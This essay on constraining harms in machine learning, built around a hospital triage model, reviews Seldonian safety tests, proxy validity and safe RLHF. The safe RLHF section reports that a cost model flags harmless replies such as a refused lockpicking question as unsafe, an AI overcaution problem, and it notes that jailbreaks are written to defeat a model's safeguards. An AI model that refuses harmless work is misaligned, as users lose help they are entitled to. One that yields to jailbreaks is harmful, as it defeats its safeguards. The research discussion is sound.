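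In industries such as aviation and chemical processing, engineers use hazard analysis so that safety doesn't depend on what one person happens to remember. A team goes through a process step by step and asks what would happen if each step went wrong in some standard way, for example if it came too late or applied to the wrong person. The team records the consequences, including those that seem unlikely. For the triage model, such an exercise might produce a list like this:

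| What could go wrong | Possible harm | Do fewer admissions make it worse? |
|---|---|---|
| The model sends home a patient who needs treatment | Deterioration or death | Yes |
| It sends home a patient with nobody to help them | Falls, missed medication | Yes |
| It sends home a patient who has to come back | Delayed treatment | Yes |
| It admits a patient needlessly | Infection on the ward | No |
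| Its mistakes fall mainly on one group | Unequal harm | Possibly |
| Staff stop questioning its decisions | Errors that nobody catches | No |

The last column comes from the theorem on omitted attributes. The objective is to avoid unnecessary admissions, so pursuing it can increase any harm that rises as admissions fall. Those harms need a constraint most. Ward infections are less urgent to constrain because the objective already tends to reduce them, unless a tight limit elsewhere drives admissions up. A constraint on the model may be the wrong tool for the problem with staff, which is not a property of the model's decisions.

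Hazard analysis finds more harms than one person would remember, but it cannot show that the list is complete. A team of doctors may still overlook the effects on relatives who care for a discharged patient. The method is also better at finding separate harms than interactions between limits. Roy and colleagues' game character met all five of its limits but failed the main task, a result that would have been hard to predict from the limits alone.

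An AI system could also write some of the rules itself. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) describes an agent that writes rules in plain language using only a yes-or-no danger signal. After one round of a task about side effects, it had a rule that certain cells on a grid were dangerous to enter from the north but safe from the west. A person can easily check such rules, but something still has to recognize the danger first, and in a hospital the signal would often come only after a patient had been harmed.

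### Limits on departing from current practice

The safety lead can get some protection against harms she never thought of if she limits how much the model changes. A relative constraint of the kind in the insulin study does not do this, because it compares the new model with current practice on one named harm. She could instead limit how often the model's decision differs from the doctors', for example to 5% of patients:

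g = (share of patients for whom the model and the doctors disagree) − 0.05.

Nothing changes for the other 95% of patients. So if a harm depends only on the decision about the patient who suffers it, its rate can rise by at most 5 percentage points, whether or not the harm is on the list. Computing the measure requires only the two decisions, not outcome data.

However, a 5-point limit is loose for a hospital that wants total recorded harm below 2%. To keep every unlisted harm from rising by more than half a point, the safety lead could let the model change only one decision in 200. The model would then avoid at most 50 admissions per 10,000 patients, whereas the cautious triage model in the earlier penalty example avoided 2,000. The bound also fails for harms that spread between patients, such as infections, or that arise because patients share beds and staff.

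Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, in their model, every gain on the machine's objective is also a gain in true value if the machine must keep every omitted attribute exactly constant and its objective weighs the remaining attributes as the person would. In the staffing case, fixing C at 40 would give a division of 30, 30 and 40 and a true value of 17.3, slightly better than at the start. But they concede that it is difficult to require a machine not to affect a large and unknown set of things.

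Other researchers have proposed adding a penalty to the objective for how far the world departs from what it would have been without the machine. Like any other penalty, this sets no limit on harm. It also penalizes good changes. A large enough penalty would stop the machine from sparing a patient a needless admission, because that changes the patient's life. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give cases where minimizing impact is the wrong instruction. The boxes might contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need, in which case nobody cares if the vase breaks. Or the vase might be sacred, and the patients might believe that breaking it will anger the gods and make them less likely to recover. Breaking the vase is the same size of change in both cases.

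The other remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyze is to revise the objective regularly. At each review, the person rewrites it to include the attributes that matter most at that moment, relative to the resources they use. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the machine then improves matters between reviews, provided it doesn't waste resources or change the world too quickly for the person to react. In the staffing case, assessments are the scarcest at the start, so rewarding them makes sense. If the hospital reviewed the objective at the partway point, it would find that B had caught up with C and that A was now the scarcest. It could stop there, with a value of 17.3 instead of 13.8.

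This fits how a hospital would probably work anyway, since incidents would reveal harms that the first list missed. But each revision means running the algorithm again, so the risk of a violation adds up over the year, as it does with monthly retraining. And revision protects only against harms that someone can see and undo before they become serious.

### The price of a longer list

Each added constraint takes a share of the permitted error. If the safety lead wants at most a 5% chance that any constraint fails, she can give each of k constraints a δ of 0.05/k. The algorithm in the insulin study divided its δ by 28 for a different reason. It tested all 27 ranges on the same data and also estimated the harm under current practice.

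For a constraint like the original one, with a 2% limit and a recorded rate of 1.3% in the sample, Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of patients each test needs:

| Constraints | δ for each | Patients in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | about 30,600 |
| 5 | 0.01 | about 47,000 |
| 10 | 0.005 | about 54,100 |
| 20 | 0.0025 | about 61,100 |

The same patients can serve for all the tests, so twenty constraints need only twice as many patients as one. When she splits δ among k constraints, the number of patients she needs grows with the logarithm of k. She can also split δ unevenly and give the smallest share to the most serious harm.

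Refusals are a larger problem. Suppose a model satisfies every constraint and has a 90% chance of passing each test. If the tests were independent, it would pass all of them 35% of the time with ten tests and 12% of the time with twenty. In practice the tests overlap, so the true figures would be higher, but each added constraint still gives a good model another chance to fail. Narrow constraints also need more data. Testing a separate limit for patients over 85 takes about as many patients over 85 as testing a general limit takes patients of any age. If they make up a tenth of the emergency department's patients, the test needs about 306,000 records instead of 30,600.

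A refusal leaves the hospital with its current practice. If doctors now send home 3% of patients who later come to harm, and a model that would send home only 1.5% is refused because it fails a minor constraint on return visits, adding that constraint has made patients less safe. The safety lead therefore has a reason to leave mild harms, and harms the objective already reduces, off the list.

She can also merge entries, for example by replacing three limits of 1% on three kinds of harm with one limit of 3% on their total. This needs only one test and no split of δ. But it lets the algorithm trade one harm for another, as the combined penalty did for blood sugar, and a model could use up the whole 3% on the worst of the three. Merging suits harms she considers equally bad, such as a fall at home and a fall in the street, but not harms as different as a return visit and a death.

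## Turning a harm into a measurable quantity

Each harm on the safety lead's list needs a measure g that the algorithm can estimate from the hospital's records. The framework requires only that the estimate be free of systematic error, not that g accurately represent the harm. Social scientists studied this second problem long before computer scientists did.

### What the framework requires of a measure

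Thomas and colleagues ask the user for a sample statistic, a formula that takes a trained system and some data and returns an estimate. They define g as the expected value of that estimate, its average over all the data sets the same source might produce. The estimate is therefore unbiased, though any single estimate may be too high or too low.

The triage measure meets this requirement easily because it is a simple average of ones and zeros, minus 0.02.

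Ratios are harder because dividing by an unbiased estimate can give a biased result. Suppose a group's true selection rate is 50%, and small samples put it at 40% half the time and 60% the other half. These estimates average 50%, but their reciprocals, 2.5 and about 1.67, average about 2.08 instead of 2. Disparate impact, one of the five fairness definitions in the grade study, is a ratio of this kind. Thomas and colleagues handle the problem by computing a confidence interval for each group's rate and combining the two into one for the ratio.

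This works but takes more data. Suppose a model predicts good grades for 50% of the men and 45% of the women in the test data, a ratio of 0.90, and the constraint requires a ratio of at least 0.80. With 1,000 students of each sex and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality gives each rate a margin of about 4.7 percentage points. The lowest plausible ratio is then 40.3/54.7 ≈ 0.74, so the algorithm returns No Solution Found. With 4,000 of each, the margin halves, the lowest plausible ratio rises to about 0.82, and the model passes.

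The requirement also favors averages and rates over extremes. A safety lead may care most about the worst decision the model will ever make, but a sample average can't estimate that.

### Construct validity

Social scientists call something they want to measure but cannot observe directly, such as poverty, intelligence or job performance, a construct. To study a construct, a researcher picks an observable proxy, such as income for poverty, and assumes a link between the two. Construct validity is the degree to which the proxy captures the construct, and reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements agree.

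Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought these ideas to machine learning. They argue that many of the harms that researchers have blamed on unfair algorithms come from a mismatch between a construct and the way someone measured it. They also divide construct validity into several kinds, each of which gives the safety lead something to ask about "harm on record after the model sends a patient home":

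| Kind of validity | Question for the triage measure |
|---|---|
| Face | Do doctors and patients find it a plausible measure of harm? |
| Content | Does it cover everything that "harm" means, including pain and lost work? |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures of harm, such as a telephone survey? |
| Discriminant | Does it also reflect something else, such as how close patients live to the hospital? |
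| Predictive | Does it predict what harm should lead to, such as later deaths? |
| Consequential | What happens once the hospital starts acting on it? |

Discriminant validity is probably the hardest test for recorded harm. This hospital records harm only when the patient comes back to it, so the measure partly reflects how far away patients live, how much money they have and how much they trust doctors.

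The hospital can test some of these properties by collecting a second measure, but content validity depends on what people mean by harm. Jacobs and Wallach describe fairness as an essentially contested construct, meaning that people disagree about what it is as well as how to measure it. That helps explain why Thomas and colleagues had five definitions of fairness to choose from. Harm is less contested, but a surgeon and a patient's daughter may still disagree about whether a week of confusion at home counts as harm.

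### Calculating the validity gap

The validity gap is the difference between the measured quantity and the real harm. In the triage example, it has a simple form. Let H be the real rate of harm after the model sends patients home, R the recorded rate, and s the share of real harms that reach the records. If the records contain no false alarms, then R = s × H, so

H = R / s.

A certificate that R is at most 2% therefore allows H to be as high as 2% divided by s. The safety lead can compensate by lowering the limit on R to s × 2%, but the test must then detect a smaller difference. The last column below shows how many patients the test needs for a candidate whose real harm rate is 1.3%, using Hoeffding's inequality with δ = 0.05.

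| Share of harms recorded (s) | Real harm allowed by a 2% recorded limit | Recorded limit that keeps real harm at 2% | Patients needed for that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.0% | 2.0% | about 30,600 |
| 0.8 | 2.5% | 1.6% | about 47,800 |
| 0.6 | 3.3% | 1.2% | about 84,900 |
| 0.2 | 10% | 0.4% | about 764,000 |

False alarms have the opposite effect. If the records also show harm for 0.5% of unharmed patients, then at s = 0.6 a 2% limit allows a real harm rate of about 2.5% instead of 3.3%. But a perfectly safe model would then have a recorded harm rate of 0.5%, a quarter of the limit, so the algorithm would reject more good candidates.

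To use the table, the safety lead has to know s. She could estimate it by having nurses telephone a random sample of 500 discharged patients. If ten of them (2%) had come to harm and the records contained six of those cases, her best guess would be s = 0.6, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.26 to 0.88. A 2% limit on recorded harm could then allow a true harm rate anywhere from 2.3% to 7.6%. Harm is rare, so she would need a much larger survey to estimate s well.

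A limit relative to current practice seems to avoid the problem. If the records catch the same share of harm under the model as under the doctors, s cancels out, and recorded harm falls exactly when real harm does. But s can change with the policy. Suppose the records catch 60% of the harm to patients who live nearby and 20% of the harm to patients who live far away, because the latter go to other hospitals. The doctors keep distant patients in, and the model sends more of them home:

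| | Harm to nearby patients | Harm to distant patients | Recorded harm | Real harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 2% | 0% | 0.6 × 2% = 1.2% | 2% |
| Model | 1% | 3% | 0.6 × 1% + 0.2 × 3% = 1.2% | 4% |

All rates are shares of all patients. The recorded harm rate is unchanged, so the model satisfies a constraint that recorded harm must not rise, yet real harm has doubled. The share of harm that gets recorded, s, fell from 0.6 to 0.3 because the model changed which patients went home. A survey of the doctors' patients would not have predicted this. Optimization can widen the gap further, since harm to distant patients adds less to the recorded rate.

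### Health spending as a proxy for need

Some widely used American medical software had a validity gap of this kind. Health systems used it to choose patients for programs that give extra help to people with complex needs. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year, on the reasoning that sicker people cost more. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital.

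The software automatically identified patients for the program if their scores were in the top 3%. At that threshold, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score. This gap arose because the software used spending as a proxy for need. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, the health system spent about $1,800 less per year on Black patients, who often had less access to care. In the notation above, spending captures a smaller share of need for Black patients than for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that Black patients would have made up 46.5% of the automatically identified group, instead of 17.7%, if equally sick patients had received equal priority.

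The software predicted cost about equally well for both races, so it would probably have satisfied a limit on the gap in average errors like the one in the grade study. A certificate for that limit would have been correct about cost, even though the program passed over sicker Black patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the same data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. Working with them, the software's manufacturer confirmed the problem in a national data set of about 3.7 million patients, where Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health and cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. New York's financial and health regulators sent a letter telling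 UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum made the software, to either show that the algorithm did not discriminate or stop using it.

The researchers could find the gap because the hospital had diagnoses and laboratory results as well as bills. Comparing these records is a test of convergent validity, which requires a second measure of the same construct that doesn't share the first one's flaw. A triage hospital with only its own readmission records can't run this test.

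### The four-fifths ratio as a proxy for discrimination

The disparate impact constraint in the grade study comes from American employment law. Thomas and colleagues trace it to an advisory committee that California convened in 1971. Under the rule, an employer that hires half of its male applicants should hire at least 40% of its female applicants, which is four-fifths of the male rate. In their supplement, Thomas and colleagues call the formula a "disparate impact proxy" and warn that machine learning definitions do not always match the legal ones.

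Under federal guidelines from 1978, a ratio of selection rates below four-fifths is generally evidence of adverse impact, but the employer can still defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. A smaller difference can also count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant. A ratio on either side of the threshold therefore doesn't settle the legal question, which also depends on facts about the job that selection rates don't include.

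The ratio can also be a poor measure of how much people lose. If an employer accepts 90% of one group and 74% of another, the ratio is 0.82 and the constraint holds, even though the employer rejects the second group 2.6 times as often. If it accepts 1% of one group and 0.7% of the other, the ratio is 0.70 and the constraint fails, even though the difference is only three jobs per thousand applicants.

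Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission a yearly independent audit and publish the ratio by sex and by race or ethnicity. The law sets no minimum ratio. For tools that score applicants, the city's rules define each group's rate as the share of its members who score above the median.

Few employers select at the median, so the audit can be accurate at that cutoff and still understate the disparity in who gets interviewed. Suppose two equally large groups of applicants have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, and the second group's average is lower by a fifth of a standard deviation. About 54% of the first group and 46% of the second score above the overall median, so the audit gives a ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only applicants who score at least 1.5 standard deviations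 above the first group's average, 6.7% of the first group and 4.5% of the second get interviews, a ratio of 0.67.

The audits have also been scarce. In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. The law lets employers judge whether their tools are covered, so an outsider cannot tell whether a missing report is a violation. The city reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but a New York State Comptroller audit published in December 2025 found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Employers with low ratios have a reason not to publish them, so the published ratios are a poor sample of hiring tools. A measure can be exact and easy to compute but still be weak evidence about the construct when the rules leave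 the cutoff to convention and the coverage to employers.

### Measures learned from human judgments

Some harms are not recorded in any database. If the triage model also wrote advice for the patients it sends home, the hospital's database would not show whether a piece of advice was dangerous, so someone would have to read it. For language models, researchers have automated this reading with a cost model, which is trained on human judgments to score how harmful a response is.

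Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied the Seldonian framework to such scores. Thomas, the lead author of the 2019 report, is one of the paper's authors. Their method, High-Confidence Safe RLHF, builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. It works as follows:

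1. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmfulness. A reward model learns to predict the first set of choices, and a cost model learns to predict the second.
2. The algorithm splits a set of prompts into one part for training the candidate and another for the safety test.
3. It trains the language model to earn a high reward while keeping its average cost, plus a margin for uncertainty, at or below a threshold τ. The margin makes the candidate more likely to pass the test.
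4. The candidate answers the held-out prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and the safety test applies a t-test to the scores. If the candidate fails, the user can keep the original model.

The measure is g = (average cost of the model's responses) − τ. It easily meets the framework's requirement, because the average score on held-out prompts is an unbiased estimate of the average score on all such prompts. The estimate would be unbiased even if the cost model had learned to score spelling instead of harm.

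The number zero is also less meaningful here than it looks, because the cost model learns from comparisons, and these cannot determine which score separates safe from unsafe responses. If the model gives two responses scores that differ by d, the predicted probability that people find the higher-scoring one more harmful is 1/(1 + e^(−d)). This probability depends only on the difference, so adding 5 to every score would fit the comparisons equally well.

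*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), which High-Confidence Safe RLHF extends, dealt with this by having crowdworkers also label each response safe or unsafe. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. Extra terms in the training then pushed the scores of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe ones below it. Chittepu and colleagues leave these terms out because, they argue, the terms artificially inflate the scores of harmful responses and deflate those of harmless ones. They still treat zero as the line above which a response is harmful. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead uses people's absolute judgments of safety, which are noisy, to infer how far a model is from its limits.

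Chittepu and colleagues tested thresholds of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. A patient can interpret a 2% limit on harm, but not a threshold of −7.

Averaging the scores can also hide a rare but serious harm. Suppose 99 pieces of discharge advice each score −1 and one, which tells a patient to stop taking a blood thinner, scores +50. The average is −0.49, so the model satisfies a limit of zero. The safety lead could instead limit the share of responses that score above zero, which here is 1%, but that limit would depend even more on where zero lies.

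### What the trials of High-Confidence Safe RLHF tested

To check the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues ran their algorithm 30 times on a small language model, Qwen2-1.5B. Each run used 1,000 training prompts resampled from the same data, with τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. They counted a run as a failure if the returned model's average cost on a large held-out set was above zero. No run failed, and every candidate passed its safety test.

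If the runs were independent, zero failures in 30 would rule out a true failure rate above about 9.5% with 95% confidence, which is just below the promised 10%. Resampling makes the runs somewhat dependent, so the evidence is a little weaker. Because the algorithm never returned No Solution Found, the trials also don't show how the safety test performs on candidates close to the limit, where mistakes are most likely. In a harder test on a larger model, Llama3.2-3B, the method satisfied all five thresholds, while Safe RLHF failed at −9 and −12, but each threshold was tested only once.

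The experiment used the same cost model to define the constraint, score the safety test and determine whether a run had failed. It therefore tests the statistical task but not whether the cost model measures the intended harm, since an error in the model would affect all three steps in the same way.

Chittepu and colleagues also used a different judge, a GPT model, to compare their Llama model's responses with those of the Safe RLHF version. They call the judge GPT-4 in the main text but GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, in the appendix.

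| Comparison with Safe RLHF | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, 100 prompts | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Harmlessness, 100 prompts | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Overall, prompts from eight categories of harm | 28% | 55% | 17% |

This evidence comes from outside the cost model and favors the method. However, if the two models were equally harmless, a split at least as uneven as 46 to 29 would still occur about 6% of the time. The comparison also shows only which response the judge found less harmful, not whether either was safe enough, so it cannot confirm that the model satisfies the constraint.

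Chittepu and colleagues also state that the guarantee assumes prompts have the same distribution in use as in training. They note that harmful prompts could become more common, or that users might rephrase them to avoid detection. Suppose ordinary prompts produce an average cost of −1 and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around the model's safeguards, produce +6. If 5% of prompts are jailbreaks, the overall average is −0.65. It rises above zero once more than one prompt in seven is a jailbreak, even though the model hasn't changed. A hospital might see a similar shift in a flu season, but people who write jailbreaks actively look for ways to defeat the model, while flu patients don't.

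### Comparing cost models with people

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that cost models of this type measure the wrong thing. Their first objection is that training on comparisons pushes one score above the other even when both responses in a pair are harmless. Five responses to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five safe-or-unsafe labels, and the imbalance grows with more responses. The comparisons can therefore push the score of a response that people labeled safe above zero. This objection targets Dai and colleagues' model, which uses the labels, and a cost model trained without them has nothing to counter the pressure.

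The second objection is that the scores react to alarming words. When a novelist asked how a character might pick a lock, the reply was that it couldn't be done without a lockpick and that the character should call a locksmith or wait. Dai and colleagues' cost model gave this harmless reply a score of 0.80, which counts as unsafe. Discharge advice that warns a patient about overdoses or internal bleeding could trigger the same error.

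Pandit and colleagues trained their own cost model on about 2,500 responses that people had labeled safe or unsafe, with no comparisons. They then had human experts check both cost models on responses to 1,000 prompts. These are the results for responses written by the Safe RLHF language model:

| | Dai and colleagues' cost model | Pandit and colleagues' cost model |
|---|---|---|
| Responses rated safe | 94 | 786 |
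| Of these, safe according to the experts | 86 | 714 |
| Of these, unsafe according to the experts | 8 | 72 |

Pandit and colleagues conclude that their model is closer to human judgment, and in one respect it clearly is. The older model rated as unsafe at least 628 responses that the experts considered safe. On XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound alarming, the newer model scored 0.91 and 0.96 on two sets of responses. The older model scored 0.07 and 0.32, and the experts' verdicts scored 0.89 and 0.92.

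For a constraint, though, missed harms matter most, and on these the ranking reverses: the newer model let through 72 unsafe responses and the older one 8. The newer model rated 214 responses unsafe. Even if all of them were, it caught at most 214 of 286 unsafe responses, so s was at most 0.75. Assuming no false alarms, a 2% limit on the share of responses it flags would then allow a true unsafe rate of at least 2.7%. The older model caught at least 89% of the unsafe responses, but only by flagging almost everything. A hospital using it would get many refusals, or a model that avoids mentioning bleeding.

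These figures depend on what Pandit and colleagues count as harm. They label a response unsafe if it contains anything that could assist misuse, whatever the user intended, and the 1,000 prompts came from their own test set. "Certifiable" in their title refers to a theorem that a large enough penalty keeps the average cost close to its limit, which is different from the certificate of a Seldonian algorithm. They run no safety test on held-out data, and in practice they choose a moderate penalty by experiment instead of the one the theorem requires.

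A later study makes it harder to rely on automated judges instead of people. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) steered language models without retraining them, using a reward model and a cost model. They scored the results on 1,024 prompts with separately trained reward and cost models and with GPT-4o mini. One method generates several complete responses and keeps the one with the best combined score. Putting weight on safety in this method made the responses much less harmful according to the learned models but changed little according to GPT-4o mini. With methods that steer the model word by word, GPT-4o mini's harmlessness ratings did rise with the weight on safety. The correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness ratings was 0.73 for GPT-4o mini and 0.13 for the learned models.

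The study's explanation is that GPT-4o mini merges the two qualities into one general impression, and it recommends the learned models for checking constraints. This is plausible, and it weakens the 2025 comparison, because GPT-4o mini's verdicts on harmlessness may partly reflect how good the responses were overall. But a low correlation shows only that the learned models separate the two scores, not that either score is right. The learned models also came from the same research group that published the preference data used to train the study's own models, so they may have the same blind spots. Human ratings of the same responses could show which judge was closer to people's views. The study also acknowledges that controlling only the average cost can miss rare but severe failures.

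The safety lead could replace the cost model with human readers in the safety test, the one step where the certificate depends on it. High-Confidence Safe RLHF used 4,000 prompts for this test in its larger experiments. If people marked each of the 4,000 answers as dangerous or not, g could be the share marked dangerous minus 2%. With δ = 0.1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 1.7 percentage points, so a candidate with up to 12 answers marked dangerous would pass. The cost model could still guide the training, where its errors would make the model less useful or lead to a refusal but would not weaken the certificate. The readers would need medical knowledge and would sometimes disagree or miss things. If they overlooked 40% of the dangerous answers, the 2% limit would allow a true rate of 3.3%, as incomplete records did.

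## Constraining harms that the data do not show

If nurses call discharged patients, or doctors read a sample of a model's answers, the safety lead can estimate how much harm goes unrecorded. This works because the harm has already happened and someone can still find it. Other harms would be missing from the hospital's data no matter how carefully anyone looked, and what she can do about them depends on why they are missing.

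| Why the data do not show the harm | Triage example | What the constraint's author can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody made the decision that would have caused it | A patient whom the doctors admitted might have died at home | Assume the worst, or randomize close decisions |
| It comes later | A patient dies ten months after going home | Wait, or limit an earlier sign of the harm |
| The evaluator cannot see it | Discharge advice ignores a drug that the reader doesn't know the patient takes | Have experts with the full records check a sample |
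| It has not happened yet | The model sends home a patient with a very rare, fatal condition | Limit a more common precursor, or forbid the decision |

### Outcomes of decisions nobody made

The triage example assumed that the records show how every patient would have fared under the candidate's decision. This holds for patients whom the doctors sent home, but nobody knows how the patients they admitted would have fared at home. If the candidate would send one of those patients home, the safety test has no outcome to score. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because past decisions determine which cases have a recorded outcome. Banks face it too, since they learn whether someone repays a loan only if they grant it.

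Suppose the doctors sent home 7,000 of 10,000 patients. The candidate would send home 6,500 of those 7,000, 100 of whom came to harm, plus 1,000 patients whom the doctors admitted. If the test scores the unknown outcomes as 0, the harm rate across all 10,000 patients is 1%. But the doctors presumably had reasons to admit those 1,000 patients. If 15% of them would have come to harm at home, the real rate is 2.5%.

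The most cautious response is to score every unknown outcome as 1. The certificate then holds whatever those outcomes would have been. But under the 2% limit, the candidate could send home very few of the patients whom the doctors admitted, fewer than 100.

The safety lead could instead assume that patients with the same age, symptoms and test results face the same risk, and use the outcomes of similar patients whom the doctors sent home. This fails if the doctors acted on something not in the record, such as how short of breath a patient looked.

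Randomization avoids that assumption. If the hospital sent home a random 10% of the patients in some borderline group, their outcomes would show what happens to the whole group, and each of them would stand for ten. The general technique, importance sampling, multiplies each recorded outcome by

(probability that the new model makes this decision) ÷ (probability that the old policy made it).

The resulting estimate is unbiased, but it varies more, because one harmed patient can now add 10 to the total instead of 1. Hoeffding's inequality requires a number of patients that grows with the square of the largest possible score, so a test that needed about 30,600 patients would need about 3.06 million. Bounds that account for the actual spread of the scores need far fewer patients. The hospital can also randomize only when its doctors are undecided, which excludes the patients for whom a mistake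 would be worst.

### Harms that come later

A decision can satisfy a constraint when it is made and still do harm later. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) shows how this can happen with bank loans. In its simulations, a borrower's credit score rises by 75 points if they repay and falls by 150 if they default, so a loan raises the expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank profits only from applicants whose chance of repayment is above 80%. A bank that maximizes profit therefore never makes a loan that lowers the borrower's expected score.

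Demographic parity, one of the five fairness definitions in the grade study, would require the bank to lend to the same share of each group. Suppose the bank lends to 80% of a large group and now has to match that rate in a much smaller, disadvantaged group. Cutting its lending to the large group would be expensive, so it lends more to the small one. For 100 applicants from the small group, the effect could be:

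| Chance of repaying | Applicants | Expected change in score per loan | Loans without the constraint | Loans with the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | +52.5 | 20 | 20 |
| 70% | 30 | +7.5 | 0 | 30 |
| 40% | 50 | −60 | 0 | 30 |
| **Average change for the group** | | | **+10.5** | **−5.25** |

The constraint holds, but the group that it protects would have been better off with no loans at all.

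Liu and colleagues simulated the same policies with 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times the profit on a repaid loan, equal lending rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers. When a default cost ten times the profit, equal lending rates did not lower it, because the bank lent more cautiously to everyone. Equal opportunity, which here requires the bank to lend to the same share of creditworthy applicants in each group, did not lower the average in either case.

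Liu and colleagues prove that both of these constraints can raise a group's average score, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the sizes of the groups, the distribution of scores and the bank's costs. The constraints are more likely to help if the bank underestimates how well the disadvantaged group repays. The model covers only one round of lending and assumes that a rejected applicant's score stays the same, but it shows that a limit on lending rates cannot guarantee anything about borrowers' later finances. Liu and colleagues suggest optimizing the group's average score directly, with a cap on the bank's lost profit. This requires a good forecast of how a loan changes a score.

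Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, developed a Seldonian algorithm that uses past outcomes instead of such a forecast. Each record contains a person's characteristics, the decision of an earlier model and a later outcome, such as the person's savings rate two years after applying for a loan. The constraint is

g = τ − (average later outcome for the group under the new model),

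where τ is the lowest acceptable average, for example the average under the earlier model. The recorded outcomes followed from the earlier model's decisions, so the algorithm reweights them by importance sampling before it runs the usual safety test.

The guarantee depends on three conditions. The earlier model must have had some chance of making every decision the new one might make. The same decision must affect the same kind of person in the same way whichever model makes it. The world must not have changed since the hospital or bank collected the data. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that this last condition is especially doubtful for delayed outcomes, because the data are old by the time they are complete.

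In the triage example, suppose the safety lead wants to limit deaths within a year and the hospital sees 100 emergency patients a day. Collecting records on 30,600 patients takes 306 days, and it takes another year to learn whether the last of them died. When the test runs, the oldest records are 22 months old. In that time, the hospital may have opened a new ward, or local home-care services may have closed.

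According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), Giguere and colleagues (2022) extended the Seldonian guarantee to cover one such change, in which the mix of people differs between training and use. That would help if the hospital started seeing more elderly patients, but it would not obviously help if going home became more dangerous for patients of every age.

Weber and colleagues tested their algorithm on records of young people in American foster care. The classifier predicted from five attributes whether each person would have a full-time job after leaving care. The constraints required the average later outcome for each race to be at least as good as under the existing classifier, with δ = 0.1. Over 500 trials, the algorithm never returned a model that violated either constraint. It returned nothing with fewer than 1,000 records, but with 4,096 it returned a model 91% of the time. Competing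 methods that enforce ordinary fairness definitions always violated the constraint for Black youth. At 1,000 records, however, their accuracy was over 90%, compared with 83% for the Seldonian algorithm.

The later outcomes in this experiment were synthetic. In the main test, Weber and colleagues computed each one as 0.9 times the classifier's prediction plus 0.1 times a random number whose distribution depended on race. The random part is the same under every model, so the constraint only requires the new classifier to predict a job for each race at least as often as the old one did. The experiment is good evidence that the reweighting and the safety test work, but it doesn't show how well the method works for a real outcome that many other things influence over two years. When Weber and colleagues made the outcome depend less on the prediction, the algorithm returned a model less often.

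### Surrogate outcomes

If a year is too long to wait for each certificate, the safety lead could limit something that happens sooner, such as return visits within a week instead of deaths within a year. Medical researchers call this a surrogate outcome. Surrogates make trials shorter and cheaper, but one that correlates with the real outcome can still mislead.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is the standard example. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, and doctors prescribed them in the reasonable expectation that they would save lives. The trial randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo, and it did so only after the drug had already suppressed their extra beats. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991), in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients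 Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, reported the results after an average of ten months:

| | Patients | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 755 | 63 | 8.3% |
| Placebo | 743 | 26 | 3.5% |

Both drugs would have passed certification under a constraint on extra heartbeats, because they reduced those beats. Most of the excess deaths came from disturbances of the heart's rhythm, which such drugs can also cause.

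In 1989, the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion that rules out such cases by requiring that the treatment affect the real outcome only through the surrogate. If it does, knowing which treatment a patient received doesn't improve a prediction of the real outcome based on the surrogate. In the heart trial, knowing the treatment did improve the prediction, because patients on the drugs died more often even though the drugs had suppressed their extra beats.

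Return visits within a week could fail in the same way. Suppose the triage model admits 100 patients with infections whom the doctors would have sent home, and sends home 100 patients with heart failure whom the doctors would have admitted. If sent home, 20 of the infection patients would have returned within a week and 2 would have died within a year. Of the heart failure patients, 5 return within a week and 15 die within a year. Compared with the doctors' decisions, the model's decisions lead to 15 fewer early returns and 13 more deaths among the patients sent home.

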